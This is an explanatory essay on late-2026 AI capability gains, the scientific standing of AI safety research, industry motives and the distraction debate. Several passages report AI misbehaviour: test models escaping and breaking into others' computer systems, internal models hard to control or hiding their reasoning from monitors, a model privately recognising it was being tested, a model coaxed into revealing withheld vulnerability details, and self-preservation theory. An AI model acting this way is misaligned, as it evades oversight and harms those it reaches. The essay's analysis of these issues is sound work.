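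The 30-point difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can carry forward from one step to the next. GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger gap in September, when it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that score to the harness. This is a fair objection to anyone who presents 100% as a property of the model alone, and the standard setup is better for comparing models. But people use models through harnesses and can improve them, so the higher figure is relevant to what a determined user could achieve. On either figure, someone who judged AI by its March score would have been badly wrong by November.

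Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have also risen, over a longer period. The test has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and its designers intended it to be the final academic test of its type. Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October when Artificial Analysis tested it for *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

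Such steep rises warrant some caution because researchers design new tests to be difficult for current models, so scores start near zero and have a long way to climb. Developers may also focus on the abilities that famous tests measure. A fast rise on two tests does not prove that all other abilities are improving as fast, or that the rise will continue. However, other measures have also risen, including the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

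AI models have gained factual knowledge, but they have made less progress in not guessing when they don't know the answer. In November 2025, the highest accuracy Jackson and colleagues recorded was 39%, and GPT-5, one of the two models that reached it, answered about half of all the questions incorrectly. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and about 12% incorrectly, on a version of the test from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Yet the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. People may be right to expect future chatbots to keep making things up and still be wrong to expect them to be no more capable.

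Experience of AI at work also goes out of date quickly. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a 2026 study by Daniotti and colleagues, which found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024 and that beginners had gained almost nothing. Another trial, cited by both He and Demirer, found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. A programmer who tried AI then and gave up on it may have decided sensibly, but it would be a mistake to assume the result still holds.

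Many people also judge AI by tools weaker than the best available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said the model would be available to developers and to subscribers on paid and business plans, and did not mention free users. Companies also steer routine work to cheaper models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Artificial Analysis typically tests models at their highest effort settings, which cost more and take longer than a quick reply in a chat window. Many people also have little recent experience with any AI tool. In the YouGov survey, 26% of Americans said they never used AI tools, and another 17% said they used them less than once a month.

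A free chatbot is good evidence about the product most people use and the harm its mistakes may cause. But the most serious kinds of misuse depend on what the best systems can do, and a free chatbot is poor evidence of that.

### Test scores and usefulness

A sceptic can accept all these scores and reply that passing tests doesn't make a model useful. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, makes this point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the model's ARC-AGI results impressive but denies that they prove general intelligence. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and thinks the model, like other recent ones, will probably do best where someone can verify the answer. He considers the robustness of the new ability the key unknown.

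There is good evidence for this view. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but no higher on its index of coding agents. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor on the coding index, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. Similarly, the programmers Demirer and colleagues studied produced far more code but only modestly more releases. Anyone who predicts from test scores alone that AI will soon transform the economy should be able to explain these results.

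However, the reply is a much weaker reason to dismiss AI safety, because being useful and being dangerous require different things. Current models disappoint when requests are vague, preferences are unwritten and results are hard to judge, as is common in office work. Many harmful tasks are more clear-cut. An attacker can easily check whether a stolen password works, and does not need the AI system to have good taste or understand a company's culture. If models do best where someone can verify the answer, as Marcus expects, they are well suited to some forms of misuse. Marcus does not find the model's weaknesses reassuring either. In the same post, he complains that outsiders know too little about how the system works to say what new risks it may bring, and adds, "I doubt the world is ready."

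Even if AI never improved again, its mistakes would still need studying. Jackson and colleagues cite one explanation for hallucination from Kalai and colleagues: most tests give credit for a correct answer and no penalty for a wrong one, so developers who train models to score well also train them to guess. AA-Omniscience takes a point off for each incorrect answer and none for saying "I don't know". Nobody has shown that such scoring would solve the problem, but the range from 4% to 59% among leading models suggests that developers have considerable control over how often their models guess.

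## Whether AI safety research is a science

Some critics call AI safety a pseudoscience, meaning that it uses scientific vocabulary but has no way to detect its errors. This criticism is fair for some of the theory about future systems and some of the field's publishing habits, but much less fair for the experiments on existing models.

### The charge

Critics of AI safety research object that "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, have no agreed definitions. This makes it hard to say exactly what a claim that either would be dangerous means. Much of the theory also concerns systems that nobody has built, which makes it hard to disprove. If today's chatbots do not resist shutdown, for example, a theorist can say that they aren't advanced enough yet. Some writers put such ideas into mathematical notation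 without defining the quantities, which makes the work look more rigorous than it is. The people who judge the work often share friends, employers and funders with the people who produced it, so they may be slow to object.

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending an AGI conference as a sceptic to sitting through another religion's service. He found the experts sincere and well-meaning, but their definitions vague, their evidence flimsy and their timelines arbitrary. People who raised doubts apologised for sounding like sceptics, which he took as showing loyalty to the group. He wants policymakers to start with harms supported by evidence, such as biased automated decisions.

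Salvaggio relies mostly on his own experience of conferences and policy meetings, even though he criticizes the field for preferring anecdotes to studies. He also attributes many apparent improvements in AI to design tricks that win users' trust, which is hard to believe given the rise in test scores since he wrote. But his complaint about definitions holds up, and people inside the field run into the same problem. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts, who often rejected his definition of human-level AI and answered using a different one. When he asked what mistakes the field had made, common answers included relying too much on theoretical argument and being too insular.

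### Where the field came from

People worried about AI long before AI safety was a field. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Neither had such a machine to experiment on, and little research followed for decades.

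Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a thought experiment about a machine that pursues its goal of making paperclips at humanity's expense. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. But until recently, most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Researchers therefore built their own training programmes and online forums, and relied on donors who shared their concerns.

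Britain and the United States announced state AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel followed. This recognition makes it harder to call the field fringe, but governments can fund poor research, so the work still needs to be judged on its merits.

### What to ask of a research field

Philosophers have never agreed on a single test that separates science from pseudoscience. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. This test works well for individual claims, but mathematics would fail it, and nobody calls mathematics a pseudoscience. Thomas Kuhn thought that a mature science has a paradigm, a set of problems and accepted ways of solving them that its members share. Some alignment researchers acknowledge that their field lacks one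 by calling it "pre-paradigmatic", but astrologers could also use that term, so it doesn't distinguish an early science from a pseudoscience.

It is more useful to ask whether a field has features that help people discover their mistakes than whether it is a science. These features include shared problems, repeatable methods, results that could have come out differently, outside review and correction of errors.

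AI safety researchers within the same speciality work on shared problems. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in an academic journal, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set out a research agenda for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. They came from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as Apollo Research, and universities including Harvard and MIT. Researchers agree less on the larger questions. Seven of McLean's interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models, while four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the scenario in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

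Many of the methods are also repeatable. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried information about them. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods. In some tests, for example, the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this.

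Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained versions for several models that anyone can download. Outsiders can repeat the method, but they cannot repeat the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic does not release that model's weights. The same problem affects a lot of research on frontier models.

### Results that could have come out otherwise

Experiments on existing models can produce unwelcome results. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined "unlearning" techniques, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the techniques tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Anyone who hoped to use unlearning as a safeguard would be disappointed by this, and nobody could have known it without the experiment. The paper's own method,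 which uses a model's individual neurons to detect harmful text, generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Theories about future systems do worse on this criterion. Instrumental convergence, for instance, is the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. An agent can rarely achieve its goal after being switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. Readers can check whether this conclusion follows and question premises such as the assumption that advanced AI systems will have stable goals. But they can't establish that the premises are true of machines that don't exist. Mathematical proofs have the same limit, since they show how an idealised agent would behave, not whether real systems resemble it.

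Physicists could work out the properties of black holes long before anyone observed one because they had a well-tested theory of gravity. Nobody has found comparable laws for advanced AI, which weakens the analogy that defenders of this work sometimes draw. A better defence is that the first superintelligent system might itself cause the catastrophe, so waiting for direct evidence could be fatal. That argument justifies doing the theoretical work but doesn't support any particular conclusion.

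Theorists can make their claims more testable by specifying how advanced a system must be for a prediction to apply, and what they expect weaker systems to do first. Researchers can already test AI agents for signs of self-preservation, though critics dispute how to interpret some of the results. Two of McLean's interviewees thought the field should focus on the possibility that human-level AI will develop from current language models, however likely that is, because researchers can study these models now. But the results may not carry over to a different kind of system. Another interviewee, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to look more like AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

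### A research programme that changed course

Interpretability also provides a test of whether safety researchers abandon an approach that is not working. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating activations into text was going better, and Anthropic was already using tools that do this in its monitoring, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

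Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Neel Nanda helped found this line of research. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda thought its most ambitious version was probably dead.

Two leading teams publicly announced that their main research programme had disappointed them, and they set aside its central goal. People who practise a pseudoscience rarely do this. A sceptic could still fairly criticise how the field chose its priorities, because hundreds of people had joined the programme when it was fashionable.

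Still, the announcement is not quite a failed prediction, because "full understanding" had no deadline and so no single result could have refuted it. Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. The team might have moved some effort to this problem even if the old programme had been going well.

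Some researchers think the pessimism is a mistake. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, re-examines the evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. A famous neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that they would have to untangle a network before they could study it. Cammarata, who had shared this view, now blames ordinary design flaws and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the early model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later design improvements, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the essay is informal, but other researchers can test its claims by training the same networks and having independent judges try to interpret the neurons.

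### Outside review and the correction of errors

Outside review is the field's weakest point. According to Transformer, one donor, Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners at the organisations whose work they assess. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, a leading venue for technical discussion; a researcher must also earn the trust of existing members. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that when staff from outside the research team reviewed a paper, they commented mostly on how it would look, not on its rigour.

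Researchers have reasons for avoiding journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in such a fast-moving field. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, and some overworked reviewers pass the job to ChatGPT. One reader of the article wrote to Transformer that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, publish at a main conference, and that Britain's institute had offered £15 million in grants as part of an effort to involve academics. Another reader called the criticism a few years out of date. Both may be right that the field is opening up, but neither gave figures for the whole field.

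Insularity increases the risk that researchers will share a blind spot, though it does not make their findings false. It also leads to duplicated effort. Some academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods.

Informal publication can nevertheless correct technical errors quickly. The sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split a model's activations into simpler components, was a popular tool in interpretability. On the forum LessWrong, Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) pointed out that these components left out a great deal. When researchers replaced a model's activations with the autoencoder's version, the model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers obscured this by reporting prediction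 error on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 but represents a much greater loss of ability.

Other specialists replied on the same page. One largely agreed. Nanda accepted the basic point but said that the loss was hard to convert into computing power and that nobody knew how to judge the quality of these tools. In a later progress update, Google DeepMind's team published negative results on sparse autoencoders and gave them lower priority. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the update among the team's outputs.

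Anthropic's team also publishes work in progress. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved tool for reading the concepts inside a model. They provide code that others can run and include a refinement from a LessWrong post. The team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. Specialists will know how much weight to give such findings, but journalists and policymakers may not.

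### What AI researchers think

If AI safety were a pseudoscience, one might expect other AI researchers to reject it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. However, 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. At least 20% must therefore have held both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, and these views are compatible.

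The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

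Many of the experts did not know basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The data do not fully support this interpretation. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers. When Field asked participants to read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, their opinions barely changed, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The most concerned participants were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning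 concepts, so a sceptic could just as well argue that worry comes from ignorance of how AI works.

The sample is another problem. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in safety may have been more willing to respond. Only about 9% of respondents, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

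A much larger survey gives a different impression. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses responses collected in mid-2024 from 4,260 people who had published AI papers. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% incorrect or inappropriate use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the field's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

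The 3% figure helps correct the impression that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but a person's greatest worry need not be their only serious one. Field cites an earlier survey of AI researchers in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The 3% also excludes alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%), which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately, so as many as 10% may have named something close to loss of control. Most of the common answers, including malicious use, fall within AI safety in the broad sense.

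O'Donovan and colleagues also compared the researchers with the British public, using surveys from 2023. Both groups picked the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries and only about 5% of those invited completed the survey. It still suggests that the public worries about specific harms not only because it knows less than the experts.

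### Whether disagreement counts against the field

Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In a mature science, people with the same evidence and methods would not usually disagree this much. The gap is good evidence that these numbers are personal judgements rather than measurements, and nobody should cite one as a scientific finding.

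Experts in every active field disagree, and it matters more whether they can say what evidence would settle the question. Experiments can settle the disagreement between Cammarata and the researchers who think networks are tangled. Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about a future event, and the evidence that would settle it may arrive too late to be useful. Their disagreement is a serious problem for forecasting the risk, but it does not cast doubt on an experiment showing that an unlearning method fails.

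Disagreement is not a reason to assume that the risk is small. Suppose someone gives a 10% weight to Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and a 90% weight to an estimate of 1%. The combined estimate is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 11%. The weights are arbitrary, so this is not a measurement of the risk, but the combined estimate would be close to zero only if the person were very confident that the pessimists are wrong.

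## The charges of self-interest and of distraction from present harms

Many people doubt warnings about AI because of who gives them. About three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and some of those leaders say that their own products could threaten human survival. One charge is that they give these warnings because doing so is good for business. Another is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Critics often make both charges at once, but the charges need separate answers because a sincere warning can still be a distraction.

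### What the companies stand to gain

The simplest version of the first charge is that warnings about AI also advertise it, since software that could overpower humanity sounds capable enough to be useful to businesses. The timing of some warnings adds to the suspicion. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes how Anthropic, then worth $965 billion, suggested a slowdown in AI development days after filing confidentially to go public. Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". Stoller's *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) says that executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" in the weeks before the share sale. It adds that the companies are probably unprofitable and face cheaper Chinese rivals.

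A subtler motive is regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulation to serve its own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is prone to this because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials know less than the industry and have to ask it for advice.

Strict rules can also benefit a large company. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that complex compliance rules would protect Anthropic from start-ups that can't afford the staff to follow them. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $10 million a year. In August 2026, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue (Kahn, 2026), so it would spend about 0.015% of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it. But a rule that covered only the developers of the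 largest models would exempt the start-up, so the advantage to large companies depends on how legislators write the rule.

An agreed slowdown might also suit the leading firms. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argues that the firms fear competition and would love to stop battling each other and have protection from China. In most industries, a pact among rivals to release new products more slowly would look like a cartel.

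The best evidence for the charge of self-interest is that AI companies keep building what they warn about. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) complains that chief executives talk like passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. The companies may not believe their warnings, or each may believe them but expect a less careful rival to take its place if it stops.

The companies' lobbying only partly fits the claim that they want to capture regulation. *AI Risks* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) argues that the regulation Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were then requesting would protect the market leaders. But it also notes that large American companies had pleaded with European lawmakers to exempt general-purpose AI from the tightest rules. A company that wanted heavy regulation as a barrier against start-ups should have welcomed those rules. It seems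 more likely that companies favour rules they can shape and resist the others. They could do this out of self-interest without having invented the danger.

### Evidence that the warnings are sincere

The fullest reply to the charge of self-interest is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026). Alexander notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei was already worried that companies would race each other and neglect safety. He cannot have invented the fear in 2013 to promote a company he co-founded in 2021. However, a sincere belief can later become convenient. Anthropic has built its reputation on caution, so its leaders would now have something to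 lose by deciding that they had been wrong.

People with no AI products to sell share the concern. Alexander cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower. But if the warnings were marketing, company staff should be more alarmed than academics. In Field's smaller survey, industry researchers were instead slightly more likely than academics to say that people overstate the risks.

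Commercial interests can also give people a reason to play down the risks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers of AI, and Bengio, an academic, began campaigning about them the same year. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

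Some disclosures have hurt the companies that made them. Within about a week of each other in summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had escaped and broken into other people's computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders later promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, citing the admissions of "the very people building this technology". A company that only wanted to seem powerful would not want that result. However, the companies may have had little choice about disclosing the break-ins, since the victims could have gone public first.

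Saunders, in *The Week Washington Found the Off-Switch on Mythos and Fable*, describes another drawback of warning about AI risk. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, told the White House that its researchers had got Anthropic's Fable model to reveal information about software vulnerabilities that the model was supposed to withhold. Saunders thinks this capability triggered the government's intervention, but that Anthropic's warnings had made it the easiest company to single out. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, describes the government's dealings with Anthropic as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", and few companies would write such a regime for themselves.

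### What insiders say

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) quotes him saying "This is not a marketing stunt" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

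Coxon gave up money to leave Anthropic. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had worked there for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. He still has equity in OpenAI, so he could profit from his own warnings if warnings raise the value of AI companies, but he has made himself poorer if they lower it. It seems unlikely that he was trying to promote his remaining shares, because he criticized OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic.

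Coxon's claims were narrower than many headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure that researchers work under, but did not call it fake. He also said private companies should not make such decisions alone. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that a race would force it to cut corners. His resignation is good evidence of what he believes and of how insiders talk, but it revealed no hidden accident or dangerous test result.

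Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Marketing does not easily explain why an employee would announce, shortly before a share sale, that the company has no solution to its central problem. A cynic could more easily dismiss Hubinger's risk estimate, which is a personal judgement, as advertising for the technology.

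In November, more than two dozen anonymous sources told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

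An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that employees are worried. But the article gives no figure for "many" employees, and its sources include people outside the companies.

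The marketing charge applies to this story too, because "too powerful to release" would make a good slogan. However, the sources also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and a publicity department is unlikely to have planted that.

### Why motive does not settle the question

A person can have a selfish reason to say something true. A locksmith profits from fear of burglars, but burglars exist, and the evidence of how common they are is in crime figures, not the locksmith's accounts. Similarly, proof that Anthropic gains from its warnings would not show that its models are safe.

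A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should change someone's mind, because it affects how much more likely the speaker is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose someone initially thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. A chief executive who profits from warnings might have an 80% chance of giving one whether or not the danger is real. Hearing it should leave the estimate at 10%, not lower it. An employee who loses money by speaking out might have a 20% chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 4% chance if it isn't. That warning is five times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 5 to 9 and the estimate rises to about 36%.

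These numbers are invented, and the second calculation probably overstates how strong the evidence from real resignations is. Giving up money shows that people believe what they say, but sincere people can be wrong, especially if their friends and colleagues all share their view. In a large workforce, somebody may also resign in alarm even if the danger is small.

Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. The journalist Casey Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, calls AI companies flawed messengers but thinks people should take their warnings seriously, and he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The lawyer Matthew Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, thinks that science-fiction scenarios do not lead to realistic policy, and he represents plaintiffs in eight copyright lawsuits over AI. It therefore helps to ask who can check a claim. When an Anthropic mathematician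 used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, other mathematicians could check the proof, whatever the company's motives. Motives matter much more for the claim that unreleased models hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them, because outsiders can't check it unless the companies give them access.

### The case that extinction talk is a distraction

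The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a well-known case for the distraction charge in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American. They list harms from AI that was already on sale, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. They also say that companies exploit people by training models on the work of artists and writers without paying them, and by hiring low-paid contractors to label disturbing material so that models can learn to avoid it.

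Hanna and Bender then argue that the extinction threat is imaginary, because language models have no understanding and cannot reason. They compare the models to the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. In their view, the research behind the warnings is often "junk science" from company laboratories, which nobody can reproduce because the companies keep their data secret. They think executives use this research to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023, which they call toothless.

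The first part of this argument is strong and does not depend on the rest. The premise about reasoning has become less convincing. Hanna and Bender doubted OpenAI's claim that its models could solve problems absent from their training data, and no training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A system can also do harm without understanding anything, whatever they mean by understanding. Their complaint about secrecy holds up better, since outsiders still can't examine the most powerful models.

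The remaining charge is that focusing on extinction takes attention away from present harms. This is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test at least part of it.

### An experiment on public concern

The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not adjust them to suit the results.

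Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

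Reading headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If such headlines distract people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares these readers' ratings of immediate harms with those of people who read no headlines. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

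| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

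Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. It falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. The third experiment's figures imply a margin of error of about ±0.3 points, so its results are compatible with a drop of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but not with one as large as 0.42. In every group, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause immediate harms.

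Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms. But the participants came from the paid-survey website Prolific and read the headlines only once, so the results may not hold for months of news coverage. They could also rate both kinds of risk as highly as they liked, whereas a newspaper's front page has limited space. A story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest, leaving readers unaware of that harm.

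### Money and legislative time

Governments and donors face the same constraint as the editor. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted, but says they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

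The record of governments is mixed. In October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as severe risks. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's series of AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024, which included one on election deepfakes. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a moratorium on data centres was gaining support among House Democrats, and more than 200 economists and AI experts were urging action on economic and social disruption. These examples don't suggest that concern about extinction has displaced all other issues in American politics.

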